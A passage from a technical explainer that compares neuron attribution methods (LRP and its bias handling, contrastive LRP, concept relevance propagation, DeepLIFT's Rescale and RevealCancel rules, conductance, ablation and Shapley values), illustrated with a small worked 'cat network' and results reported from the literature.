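| c | −1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| a3 | −2 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Bias | 1 | 1 |

The bias absorbs the whole score. Since c has no relevance to pass on, the ear neurons a1 and a2 also get 0. The other rules don't help, because they all multiply by the activation and c is inactive. LRP therefore gives the ear neurons no credit for keeping c switched off. DeepLIFT can credit them because it uses reference activations.

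Most cases are less extreme, but any bias breaks conservation among the neurons. Bach and colleagues show that under the basic rule, the neurons below neuron j get a total of

Rⱼ · (1 − bⱼ / zⱼ)

A positive bias on an active neuron reduces the relevance it passes to the layer below, and a negative bias increases it. For example, if a neuron with relevance 1 has one input of 3 and a bias of −2, its total input is 1, and the neuron below gets a relevance of 3. These gains and losses build up from layer to layer, so a neuron with relevance 3 in one layer is not necessarily more important than a neuron with relevance 2 in another. It is safer to rank neurons within a layer.

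There are three common ways to handle the bias:

- **Count it in the denominator and discard its share.** *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes this version, and *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) notes that the bias absorbs relevance under all the rules in that software. The missing relevance is at least visible as a gap between the layer's total and the class score.
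- **Leave it out of the denominator.** Gu and colleagues do this. The neurons then share all the relevance, so in the last example the neuron below gets 1 instead of 3. In the cat network, the contributions to s would add up to 0, and the rule would have to divide 0 by 0.
- **Redistribute its share among the neurons.** Bach and colleagues mention this option. It restores conservation but can produce nonsense.

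The third option misassigns credit in the cat network. Splitting the bias's share equally gives 0.5 to c and 0.5 to a3. The same procedure one layer down gives a1 and a2 0.25 each. The scores for a1, a2 and a3 add up to 1, as conservation requires, but half the credit for "cat" has gone to a3, an inactive beak detector. I would discard the bias's share and report how much of the score is lost. If most of the score is missing from the layer of interest, the ranking explains little of the decision.

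### Telling classes apart

LRP starts from a raw class score, so it can also give high scores to neurons that don't distinguish the class from others. Gu and colleagues found an extreme case of this in the heatmaps of three image networks. They used the positive-only rule in all but the first layer and computed heatmaps for each network's top three classes and ten others chosen at random. The heatmaps for one image were almost identical across classes. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the heatmap for "zebra" highlighted both animals.

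Their explanation is that the same neurons are active whichever class is being explained, and only active neurons can receive relevance. This applies to every standard rule, but the positive-only rule probably makes the overlap between classes worse because it discards the negative contributions that differ between them. Since they tested only that rule, their conclusion that LRP in general can't tell classes apart is too broad. Other researchers have also found that the results of many LRP variants depend little on a network's later layers.

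A made-up last hidden layer with three neurons illustrates the problem. Both classes have a score of 8:

| Neuron | Activation | Weight to zebra | Weight to elephant | Relevance for zebra | Relevance for elephant | Zebra minus elephant, negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Stripes | 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Trunk | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |

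The legs neuron gets 80% of the relevance for either animal. Gu and colleagues propose contrastive LRP to remove this shared part. It runs LRP a second time for an opposite class, subtracts the result and sets negative values to 0, as in the last column. CLRP1 builds the opposite class by spreading the target's score over all the other classes, while CLRP2 builds it by flipping the sign of the weights into the target class.

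The choice between these versions affects how neurons are ranked. Flipping the zebra weights makes trunk the only positive contributor, so it gets all 8 points in the second run. Subtracting the second run's scores from the first leaves legs at 6.4 and stripes at 1.6, as before. With the positive-only rule, CLRP2 can never change the ranking in the last hidden layer, because no neuron has both a positive and a negative weight to the same class. It only has an effect in earlier layers, where both runs pass through the same weights.

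Gu and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 50,000 ImageNet images by replacing the 9 × 9 patch around the most relevant point with average values and measuring how far the true class's output fell. In AlexNet, the average fall was 0.162 for LRP, 0.209 for CLRP1 and 0.203 for CLRP2. In VGG16, the gain was small (0.371 for LRP, 0.384 for CLRP1 and 0.391 for CLRP2), and both contrastive versions scored below guided backpropagation (0.448), an older method whose heatmaps are known to look alike for different classes. So this test doesn't seem to measure class discrimination very well. The side-by-side heatmaps, in which contrastive LRP separates the zebra from the elephant, are better evidence of it.

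They also applied the method to eight active neurons in a fully connected layer of VGG16, starting the backward pass from each neuron instead of from a class. The network had classified the input image as a toyshop. Ordinary LRP produced nearly the same heatmap for all eight neurons. CLRP2 linked different neurons to different toys, such as the lion, the gorilla and the panda, although two neurons shared the tiger. The researchers then blanked out the patch that mattered most to each neuron and recorded the activations of all eight. Activation often fell most in the neuron whose patch was blanked out.

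This supports the heatmaps, but it covers eight neurons on one image (other neurons reportedly gave similar results). Blanking out pixels also only shows what activates a neuron, while the main question here is how much the neuron contributed to "toyshop".

### Conditioning the pass on chosen neurons

A high relevance score shows that a filter mattered but not what it responded to. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), which Achtibat and colleagues developed, addresses this by letting relevance flow only through chosen neurons. The message from neuron j to neuron i becomes

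(zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · δⱼ · Rⱼ

where δⱼ is 1 for the chosen neurons in a layer and 0 for the others. Layers in which nobody has made a choice work as usual.

Suppose that a "dog" score of 8 reaches a layer in which a fur filter has relevance 5 and an eye filter has relevance 3. Setting δ to 0 for the eye filter sends only the fur filter's 5 points downward. In the layers below, these points show which simpler filters the fur filter relied on, and at the pixels they show where the network found fur. Ordinary LRP assigns the fur filter its score of 5, so CRP inherits any mistake the LRP rule makes in ranking the filters.

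Achtibat and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace a VGG16 filter that responds to animals on branches. On a photograph of a bee-eater, the filter's relevance came partly from filters for horizontal wood and partly from filters for bright feathers. These labels are the researchers' interpretation of example images. They chose the examples by a filter's relevance instead of its activation, so each example shows a case in which the network used the filter.

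Their most useful result about neurons concerns four filters that all respond to buttons or keys. The filters' activations were partly similar on the same image, but their relevance differed. On a picture of a remote control, the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. On a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth filter mattered little for either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. Grouping neurons by activation would have hidden these differences, as would the positive-only rule, which has no negative scores.

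A user study tested whether people can use the explanations. The researchers trained one network to rely on a black border around images and another to ignore it. They asked online workers, 25 for each explanation method, whether the border had affected a prediction. With CRP, the workers recognized 89% of the cases in which it had and 73% of those in which it had not. Ordinary LRP and the other methods scored lower. The best of them reached 75% and 53%, and guessing would give 50%. This is good evidence that the explanations are informative to non-experts, though the workers knew which flaw to look for.

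The researchers also intervened on filters directly. In a photograph of a safe, LRP assigned relevance to a watermark, and CRP traced this to several filters for white strokes in written characters. They set the 20 most relevant filters for that region to zero, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top four classes. They concluded that the watermark helped but was not decisive, because the network could still recognize the safe. They then searched for other images in which one of these filters had high relevance, and found similar watermarks in several more classes, including whistles, mops and can openers. The same filter also helped the network recognize a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so deleting it to remove the reliance on watermarks could make the network worse at recognizing those classes.

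## Scoring neurons with DeepLIFT

LRP assigned none of the score to the ear neurons of the cat network because the bias absorbed all of it. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) avoids this by running the network on both the input and a reference, then dividing the difference between the two outputs among the neurons. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out.

### Differences and multipliers

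Let Δx be neuron x's activation on the input minus its activation on the reference. DeepLIFT gives each neuron a contribution C(x, t) to a target t, such as a class score. The contributions from a layer must add up to the target's own difference:

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta. It holds for any set of neurons that is necessary and sufficient to compute the target, usually the neurons in one layer.

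A neuron's multiplier is its contribution per unit of difference, m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx. It resembles a gradient, but it covers the whole step from the reference to the input instead of a tiny one. Multipliers also combine across layers as gradients do. If the neurons yⱼ lie between x and t, then

m(x, t) = Σⱼ m(x, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t)

The full procedure is:

1. Run the reference through the network and store every activation.
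2. Run the input through the network and subtract the stored values to get each neuron's Δ.
3. Compute a multiplier for each step of the calculation. In a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight. For a ReLU or another function of a single number, the Rescale rule divides the change in the function's output by the change in its input.
4. Chain the multipliers backward from the class score to the layer of interest.
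5. Multiply each neuron's multiplier by its Δ.

The cat network has c = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2) and s = 1 − c − 2·a3. The reference is the blank photograph, where a1, a2 and a3 are 0. On the cat photograph, the input to c falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2, and c falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The Rescale multiplier is the change in c divided by the change in its input, −1 / −2 = 0.5. Since a1 has a weight of −1 in the input to c, and c has a weight of −1 in s, the multiplier from a1 to s is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5.

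| Neuron | On the reference | On the cat | Δ | Multiplier to s | DeepLIFT score | Gradient × activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The scores of a1, a2 and a3 add up to 1, and so do those of c and a3. The point for c is the ears' combined score, measured one layer later, so adding all four scores would count it twice.

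Gradient × activation gives the ears a score of 0 because the saturated ReLU passes no gradient back. The Rescale multiplier is 0.5, the ReLU's average slope as its input goes from 1 to −1, because the slope is 1 for half of that range and 0 for the other half.

Gradients also fail just above a threshold. Suppose y = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.9, gradient × activation gives x a score of 0. At x = 10.1, the score is 10.1 and the bias gets −10, though y is only 0.1. With a reference of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this problem in a network that searched DNA for short patterns, where gradient × input could give weak matches scores that were too high.

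A neuron with a negative DeepLIFT score can still be important, because the score means that the neuron's difference from its reference activation moved the output below its reference value. For an adversarial example, the clean original is an obvious candidate for the reference.

Captum's *DeepLift*, part of a library for explaining PyTorch networks, can also return a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the scores and the actual change in output. A large gap suggests that something went wrong, but a gap of zero only confirms that the total is right, not that the credit is divided correctly. For example, splitting the cat's bias equally under LRP gave half the credit to an inactive beak detector, even though those scores also added up to 1.

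The ears get equal scores only because they have equal weights. Suppose that c = ReLU(1 − a1 − 3·a2). Either ear alone is still enough to keep c at 0, but the input to c now falls by 4, the multiplier is 0.25, and the scores are 0.25 for a1 and 0.75 for a2. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) lists as a general weakness of DeepLIFT that redundant features can get unequal scores unless the network treats them symmetrically. A neuron with a low score may therefore be enough on its own to produce the same output.

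### When positive and negative inputs cancel

The Rescale rule applies a single multiplier to everything that enters a neuron, which can hide how the inputs interact. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network that outputs the lesser of two activations:

o = i1 − ReLU(i1 − i2)

When i1 = 3 and i2 = 2, the ReLU's input and output are both 1, so o = 3 − 1 = 2. With a reference of 0, the ReLU's multiplier is 1. Neuron i1 contributes 3 directly and −3 through the ReLU, so its score is 0 and i2's score is 2, even though the output would be 0 if either neuron were 0.

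RevealCancel, the other DeepLIFT rule, gives positive and negative inputs separate multipliers. Let x⁰ be the reference input to the function f, and let Δx⁺ and Δx⁻ be the sums of the positive and negative changes that reach it. Then

Δy⁺ = ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½·[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

The multipliers are Δy⁺ / Δx⁺ and Δy⁻ / Δx⁻. Each formula averages the effect of adding one part before the other with the effect of adding it after.

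In the example, Δx⁺ = 3 and Δx⁻ = −2. Adding 3 first raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3, and adding it after −2 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the average change is 2. Adding −2 first changes nothing, and adding it after 3 lowers the output from 3 to 1, so the average change is −1. The ReLU enters o with a minus sign, so i1 gets 3 − 2 = 1 and i2 gets −(−1) = 1.

Shrikumar and colleagues call the Rescale result misleading. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan discuss the same function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Their own method, integrated gradients, also gives all the credit to the smaller input, but they consider the choice between that and an equal split somewhat subjective. The smaller input does set the output, since raising i1 from 3 to 4 has no effect. But the equal split is more useful for finding every neuron that a decision needs, because a score of 0 would exclude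 i1.

However, RevealCancel can pass noise down the network. Suppose that a ReLU with a reference of 0 receives inputs of +3 and −4. Its output is 0 in both runs, so Rescale gives both inputs a score of 0, while RevealCancel gives them +1.5 and −1.5. These nonzero scores are informative if real evidence kept a detector switched off, but not if the inputs were noise.

Shrikumar and colleagues found that the best place to use RevealCancel depended on the task. They trained a network on simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters to detect, among other things, whether two patterns were both present. Rescale, gradient × input and integrated gradients occasionally missed one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this, but using it in the convolutional layers too made the scores noisier. On handwritten digits, RevealCancel in every layer worked best. These scores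 were for inputs, but in a later test on hidden neurons, the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel also predicted the effects of ablations better than Rescale alone.

That mixture is the genomics default in the original software, kundajelab's *DeepLIFT*, which can score any chosen layer. Many users of other tools can't use the mixture. Captum supports only Rescale, and kundajelab explains that RevealCancel is hard to add to tools that replace a framework's gradient functions.

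Max-pooling and multiplication need their own rules. A max-pooling layer may select one neuron on the input and a different one on the reference. If two pooled neurons have activations of 5 and 0 on the input and 0 and 4 on the reference, the maximum rises only from 4 to 5, but using the ordinary gradient would give the first neuron a score of 5. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT by Shrikumar and colleagues gives it a multiplier of 1/5, and so a score of 1.

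Multiplication causes a similar error. Suppose one neuron rises from 0 to 2, another rises from 0 to 1, and the network multiplies them. The product rises by 2, but gradients give each neuron 2 points, a total of 4. Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT loses summation-to-delta in such cases if it uses the ordinary gradient. The 2016 version multiplies each neuron's change by the average of the other neuron's two values, so each gets 1 point. For networks with gates, kundajelab recommends DeepSHAP, a related tool that preserves the total. DeepSHAP can assign credit to a gate, unlike the LRP rule that gives all the credit to the signal.

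### How DeepLIFT relates to LRP

Ancona and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and LRP with the epsilon rule are both versions of backpropagation. Both keep the gradient's weights and paths but replace the slope of each nonlinear function with another number. Here z is the input to the nonlinear function f, a is the activation of the neuron being scored, and a bar marks a value on the reference:

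| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Final step: multiply by | Factor at c in the cat network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | f′(z) | a | 0 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | f(z) / z | a | 0 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄) | a − ā | 0.5 |

The proof for LRP goes backward one layer at a time, so it covers hidden neurons as well as pixels. It assumes that ε is small enough to ignore and that the denominators include the biases.

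The table makes it fairly easy to see when the methods agree:

- LRP equals gradient × activation if every nonlinearity is a ReLU.
- LRP equals DeepLIFT if the reference is zero, the network has no biases and every nonlinearity has f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. All the reference values are then 0.
- All three agree in a ReLU network that has no biases and a reference of zero.

They also agree in any purely linear network if the reference is zero. Networks often have nonzero biases, so DeepLIFT usually gives different scores from the other two. In the cat network, c's input starts at 1 on the blank photograph because c has a bias of 1.

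LRP and DeepLIFT can differ greatly for the sigmoid function, which equals 0.5 at an input of 0. At z = 0.01, LRP's factor is about 0.5025 / 0.01, or 50. DeepLIFT's factor with a reference of 0 is about 0.25, which is close to the true slope. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-rule LRP failed to give meaningful results in networks with sigmoid activations, and they suspect that these large factors are the cause.

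LRP and DeepLIFT differ both in how they distribute credit and in the total they preserve. LRP divides the class score, while DeepLIFT divides the score's difference from its reference value. With the bird as the reference, DeepLIFT distributes 3 points for the cat photograph, but LRP still distributes 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore simplifies slightly too much when it says that the methods differ only in how they distribute credit.

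### Two networks that compute the same function

Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP and DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks whose outputs are the same on every input. They call the missing property implementation invariance. Training might arrive at either network, depending on its random starting point, and they argue that an explanation shouldn't depend on such accidents. Their counterexample uses these two networks:

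f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

(The appendix misprints the outer step of g, but the argument depends on the version used here.) If x1 is at least 1, ReLU(x1) − 1 equals ReLU(x1 − 1), so the outputs are the same. If x1 is below 1, neither outer ReLU has a positive input, so both outputs are 0.

At x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, both outputs are 1. With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule works as follows:

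- In f, the input to the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0.5, so x1 gets 1.5 and x2 gets −0.5.
- In g, the input to the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1. The inner ReLU's input rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, which gives a multiplier of 2/3. So x1 gets 2 and x2 gets −1.

Sundararajan and colleagues report that LRP also scores the two networks differently, but this depends on how LRP handles biases. If the denominators exclude the biases, LRP gives the same scores as DeepLIFT here, 1.5 and −0.5 for f and 2 and −1 for g. If the denominators include them, the basic rule equals gradient × input in a ReLU network. It then gives 3 and −1 for both networks, because identical functions have identical gradients.

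The objection still applies to other LRP rules. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) gives the example of a rule that splits relevance equally at each multiplication, applied to the product x1·x2·x3 with a relevance of 24. If the network multiplies x1 and x2 first, x3 gets 12 and the others get 6 each. If it multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets 12 and the others get 6 each.

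One reply is that people who ask about internal neurons are already asking about one particular implementation. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that an attribution method could be defined to depend on the implementation as well as the function. The reply clearly works for neurons that exist in only one of the networks. Network f contains the neuron ReLU(x1) and g contains ReLU(x1 − 1), so we have no reason to expect these two neurons' scores to match.

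DeepLIFT also meets a weaker requirement, that rescaling a neuron should not change its score. If someone doubles a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halves its outgoing weights, the network computes the same function and the neuron is essentially the same. The neuron's Δ doubles and its multiplier halves, so its score stays the same, whereas the raw gradient would halve.

But the reply doesn't cover the neuron ReLU(x2). In both networks, it has an activation of 1 and an outgoing weight of −1, and setting it to zero raises the output from 1 to 2. DeepLIFT still gives it −0.5 in f and −1 in g, because the networks apply the threshold of 1 in different places. In f, both hidden neurons feed the ReLU that has the threshold, so both lose half their credit. In g, the threshold applies only to x1. This is a real difference in implementation, but it seems a poor reason to call ReLU(x2)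 twice as important in g. Conductance, a path-based method, gives it −0.5 in both networks.

The reply is weaker still when neurons within one network cancel each other, because they belong to the implementation but together have no effect on its output. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) added two such neurons to a layer of VGG19, an image network. Both collected activations from parts of the image that were disconnected from the output and passed them to the next layer with opposite signs, so the output never changed. Under LRP's positive-only rule, almost all the relevance moved to the new positive neuron and then to the disconnected parts of the image.

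A smaller case shows that RevealCancel shares this weakness. Let y = ReLU(r + u1 − u2), where u1 and u2 always copy the same source, so the source can't affect y. Let every activation be 1 on the input and 0 on the reference. Rescale gives 1 to r, 1 to u1 and −1 to u2, so the source gets 0. RevealCancel gives 0.75 to r, 0.75 to u1 and −0.5 to u2, so the source gets 0.25.

Implementation invariance therefore still matters for internal neurons, mainly when comparing networks. Shrikumar and colleagues concede that DeepLIFT's lack of it is a reason not to prefer the method in every case. If a neuron's score doubles after retraining, the neuron may have a larger effect on the output, or a threshold elsewhere in the network may have changed. Ablating the neuron in both versions can help distinguish these cases, as it does for ReLU(x2).

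## Scoring neurons by path integration, ablation and Shapley values

DeepLIFT compares a network's state on the reference with its state on the input, without evaluating the states in between. Slower methods run the network many more times. Path integration follows the output through the intermediate states, ablation switches neurons off and records the effect, and Shapley values average the effects of many ablations. Researchers often judge fast methods such as DeepLIFT by how well they match the slower ones. But the slower methods also disagree with one another, even on the cat network, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a fast method is wrong.

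### Following the path from the reference to the input

Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, fades the input in from the reference. At a fraction α of the way from the reference x′ to the input x, the network receives x′ + α(x − x′). Input feature i then gets its total change times the average gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ) dα

F is the output, and the gradient is the one at point α. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended this to hidden neurons. By the chain rule, the gradient for xᵢ is a sum of parts, one for each neuron in a hidden layer. Their measure, conductance, keeps only the part that passes through neuron y:

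Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Each term of the sum gives the credit that a single input feature gets through the neuron. In the network that rates reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found three filters that carried much of the credit for the phrase "not good". They then searched about 4,000 sentences for those with high conductance through these filters. Most of the examples they show contain a negation or faint praise, with a few errors.

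The formula is expensive as written because it needs the gradient of every neuron with respect to every input feature. Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one test to 100 images for this reason. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the input features drop out:

1. On a straight path, xᵢ changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so dxᵢ/dα can replace that difference.
2. The sum can move inside the integral. Since ∂F/∂y is the same for every i, it comes out of the sum, which leaves ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · [Σᵢ (∂y/∂xᵢ) · (dxᵢ/dα)] dα.
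3. By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is dy/dα, the rate at which the neuron's activation changes as the input fades in.

The result is

Cond(y) = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

Conductance is integrated gradients with the hidden layer in place of the input, except that the hidden activations usually follow a curved path as the input moves in a straight line. The scores of a whole layer add up to the integral of dF/dα, which is F(x) − F(x′), so conductance is complete.

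Shrikumar and colleagues call their version Neuron Integrated Gradients. In practice, it replaces the integral with n steps:

Cond(y) ≈ Σₖ (∂F/∂y at step k) · (yₖ − yₖ₋₁), for k = 1 to n

Here yₖ is the neuron's activation at α = k/n. One forward and one backward pass per step compute these values for every neuron at once. DeepLIFT is even faster because it needs no integration steps.

In the cat network, c = ReLU(1 − a1 − a2) and s = 1 − c − 2·a3. Suppose that the ear neurons rise evenly as the cat fades in from the blank photograph, so that a1 = a2 = α. The input to c is then 1 − 2α, which reaches 0 halfway. Up to that point, the gradient of s with respect to each ear is 1, and after it the gradient is 0. So a1 and a2 each get

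∫ 1 · 1 dα from 0 to 0.5 = 0.5

Neuron c has a gradient of −1 throughout, and its activation falls at a rate of 2 in the first half, so it gets (−1) · (−2) · 0.5 = 1. The beak neuron a3 never changes, so it gets 0.

With only ten steps, each ear gets 0.4, because the gradient is 1 at the first four steps and 0 from the fifth on (counting a ReLU's slope at 0 as 0). With 100 steps, each gets 0.49. Comparing the total with the actual difference in output therefore shows whether n is large enough.

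Leaving out the factor dy/dα gives a measure that Dhamdhere and colleagues take from Leino and colleagues and call internal influence. This measure can give a neuron's score the wrong sign. Neuron c, for example, gets −1 even though its fall caused s to rise.

### Other paths for the same neuron

"Integrated gradients for neurons" can also mean applying integrated gradients to the neurons' own activations, with a baseline of 0, as *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021) does. If a whole layer moves from zero to its actual activations in a straight line, the ears still get 0.5 each, but an inactive neuron such as c always gets 0.

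This variant also loses an advantage of conductance. Because conductance uses a path that starts at the input, it gives the neuron ReLU(x2) the same score in the equivalent networks f and g from the previous section. The variant straightens the path in the hidden layer, so it scores the neuron −0.5 in f and −1 in g, as DeepLIFT does.

A third option is to vary one neuron's activation while holding the rest of its layer at their final values. Integrating the gradient over that single activation gives the change in output between its two end points, which is the same as the effect of ablating the neuron. Each ear therefore scores 0. A study that reports integrated gradients for neurons needs to state what varies along the path.

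### Switching neurons off

Ablation needs no gradients and measures a real change in the network's output. The simplest form removes one neuron at a time. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) did this for every channel of ResNet-50, an image network, and measured the effect on ImageNet. On average, the 100 images that activated a channel most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total impact. People often interpret a neuron by looking at such images, but the images evidently show little of the neuron's effect on the network.

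"Removed" can be defined in several ways, and the table shows how far s falls on the cat photograph under three of them. As in the earlier example of an average reference, the mean of a1, a2 and c is 0.5.

| Neurons removed | Set to 0 | Set to the mean | Set to the value on the blank photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 and a2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

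Lundstrom and colleagues choose zero because an activation of 0 in a ReLU neuron means that its feature is absent. This suits the ear neurons but not c. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) fixes a filter at its mean output over a set of images, which blocks its information but keeps the average signal that later layers receive. In the cat network, this hides the ears completely, just as using the average photograph as the reference did. Shrikumar and colleagues use the reference value, which seems the right choice for testing DeepLIFT or conductance because their scores already measure differences from the reference.

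None of the three definitions helps when the ears are removed one at a time, because each ear backs up the other. Single ablation can also give too much credit, which happens when neurons need each other. In the earlier network that outputs the lesser of two activations, 3 and 2, setting either to zero lowers the output from 2 to 0. Each neuron is therefore credited with 2, for a total of 4, which is twice the actual output.

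This makes single ablation a doubtful yardstick. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures with the drop in score after removing one filter:

| Measure | Correlation, ImageNet network | Correlation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |

Dhamdhere and colleagues warn that the comparison artificially favours gradient × activation, because removing filters one by one is much like taking a gradient. The cat network supports this, since gradient × activation matches single ablation to zero perfectly only because both give every neuron a score of 0. The negative correlation for internal influence is more informative. They attribute it to the factor that internal influence leaves out, because the word vectors in the sentiment network are mostly negative.

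Removing several neurons together partly avoids the backup problem. On the ImageNet images, removing the highest-conductance filters changed the predicted label after 3.7 filters on average and 16 at most. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed it for only 5 of 100 images. Shrikumar and colleagues instead removed a fixed group, the 10% of a layer's neurons furthest from their reference activations, and compared the change in output with the sum of the group's scores. Conductance passes this test for the cat network's ears, because their scores of 0.5 each add up to the effect of removing both.

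Accuracy after a group ablation can still be hard to interpret. Lundstrom and colleagues used conductance to prune a ResNet. Pruning a convolutional layer this way quickly made the network very accurate on lemons, while its accuracy on the median category fell below the level for random pruning. Pruning may have preserved the neurons for lemons, but the network would produce the same numbers if it labelled far too many pictures "lemon".

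The larger difficulty is choosing the groups. Inception-v3, a widely used image network, has 17,216 filters before its final layer, which makes about 148 million pairs. Nobody knows in advance whether backups come in pairs or in groups of dozens.

### Averaging over every group

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all possible groups. It comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's payoff among its members. Ghorbani and Zou treat the neurons as the members and the network's performance as the payoff. Let V(S) be the performance when the neurons in the set S work and all others are ablated. With n neurons, the value of neuron i is

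φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S of neurons that leaves out neuron i, |S| is the number of neurons in the set, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of that size. Equivalently, if all neurons start ablated and are restored one by one, the Shapley value is the change in performance when neuron i returns, averaged over all possible orders.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing the full payoff that has these three properties: a neuron that never makes a difference gets 0, interchangeable neurons get equal values, and a neuron's values for two performance measures add up to its value for their sum. *Shapley Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2024) gives the total of the values as the performance of the whole network, V(N), minus its performance with every neuron ablated. Ghorbani and Zou give the total as V(N), which is only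 correct if the network scores 0 with every neuron ablated. The distinction hardly matters for accuracy on 1,000 classes, where guessing gets 0.1%, but it matters a lot for a network with two classes.

For the cat photograph, let V be the score s, and let an absent neuron take its value on the blank photograph. Whichever of the ear neurons a1 and a2 is restored first raises s from 0 to 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5.

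That calculation leaves c free to respond. Ghorbani and Zou score filters from all layers together, because scoring each layer separately would miss interactions between layers. Suppose c is also a player in the game and is held at 1 until it is restored. Then s rises to 1 only once c and at least one ear have been restored. Restoring c triggers this rise in four of the six possible orders, and restoring each ear triggers it in one, so c gets 2/3 and each ear gets 1/6. DeepLIFT and conductance credit the same point once in each layer, but here the layers share it, so an early neuron can score low because a later neuron that passes on its signal gets most of the credit.

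The scores here also depend on what "absent" means. If absent neurons were set to zero, the ears would still get 1/6 each, but c would get −1/3, because restoring c before either ear would lower s from 1 to 0.

### Making the average affordable

An exact calculation for 17,216 filters would need 2^17,216 groups. Ghorbani and Zou combine three shortcuts.

The method starts by sampling random orders of the filters. For each order, starting from the intact network, it removes the filters one at a time and records the drop in accuracy after each removal on a random batch of 128 images. Each drop is one sample of the removed filter's Shapley value.

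Removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins its accuracy, so they also stop early: once accuracy falls below a threshold, they count all remaining drops as zero. This saves more than 90% of the work for each order. (The threshold is 20% in one appendix and 10% in another.) As a result of stopping early, the values mostly reflect what a filter does in a nearly intact network.

The last shortcut is a bandit search, which keeps an estimate and a confidence interval for each filter. To find the top 100, it continues to sample only the filters whose interval contains the 100th-largest estimate, since the others are already clearly in or out. Ghorbani and Zou tested this on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters, which they had trained to classify faces by gender. The search needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling needed, and the two rankings were almost the same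 (rank correlation 0.988).

Even so, scoring Inception-v3 took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each. Ghorbani and Zou report 19 hours for conductance and conclude that the two methods need about the same amount of computation. But they computed conductance separately for each filter, which Neuron Integrated Gradients makes unnecessary. With their 100 images and 50 steps, the faster formula would have needed about 5,000 forward and backward passes, whereas they report 46 million. Conductance therefore needs far less computation than Shapley values.

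### The removal test and later evidence

Ghorbani and Zou computed the values on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested them on the other half. Removing the highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 had these effects:

| Filters removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Top 10 | 38% |
| Top 20 | 8% |
| 20 at random | Unchanged |

Removing the 30 filters with the highest Shapley values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Ranking by conductance required removing about twice as many. For a single class, "carousel", with both methods using the same 25 images, removing the top 20 filters reduced accuracy to 8% when they were ranked by Shapley value and to 40% when they were ranked by conductance.

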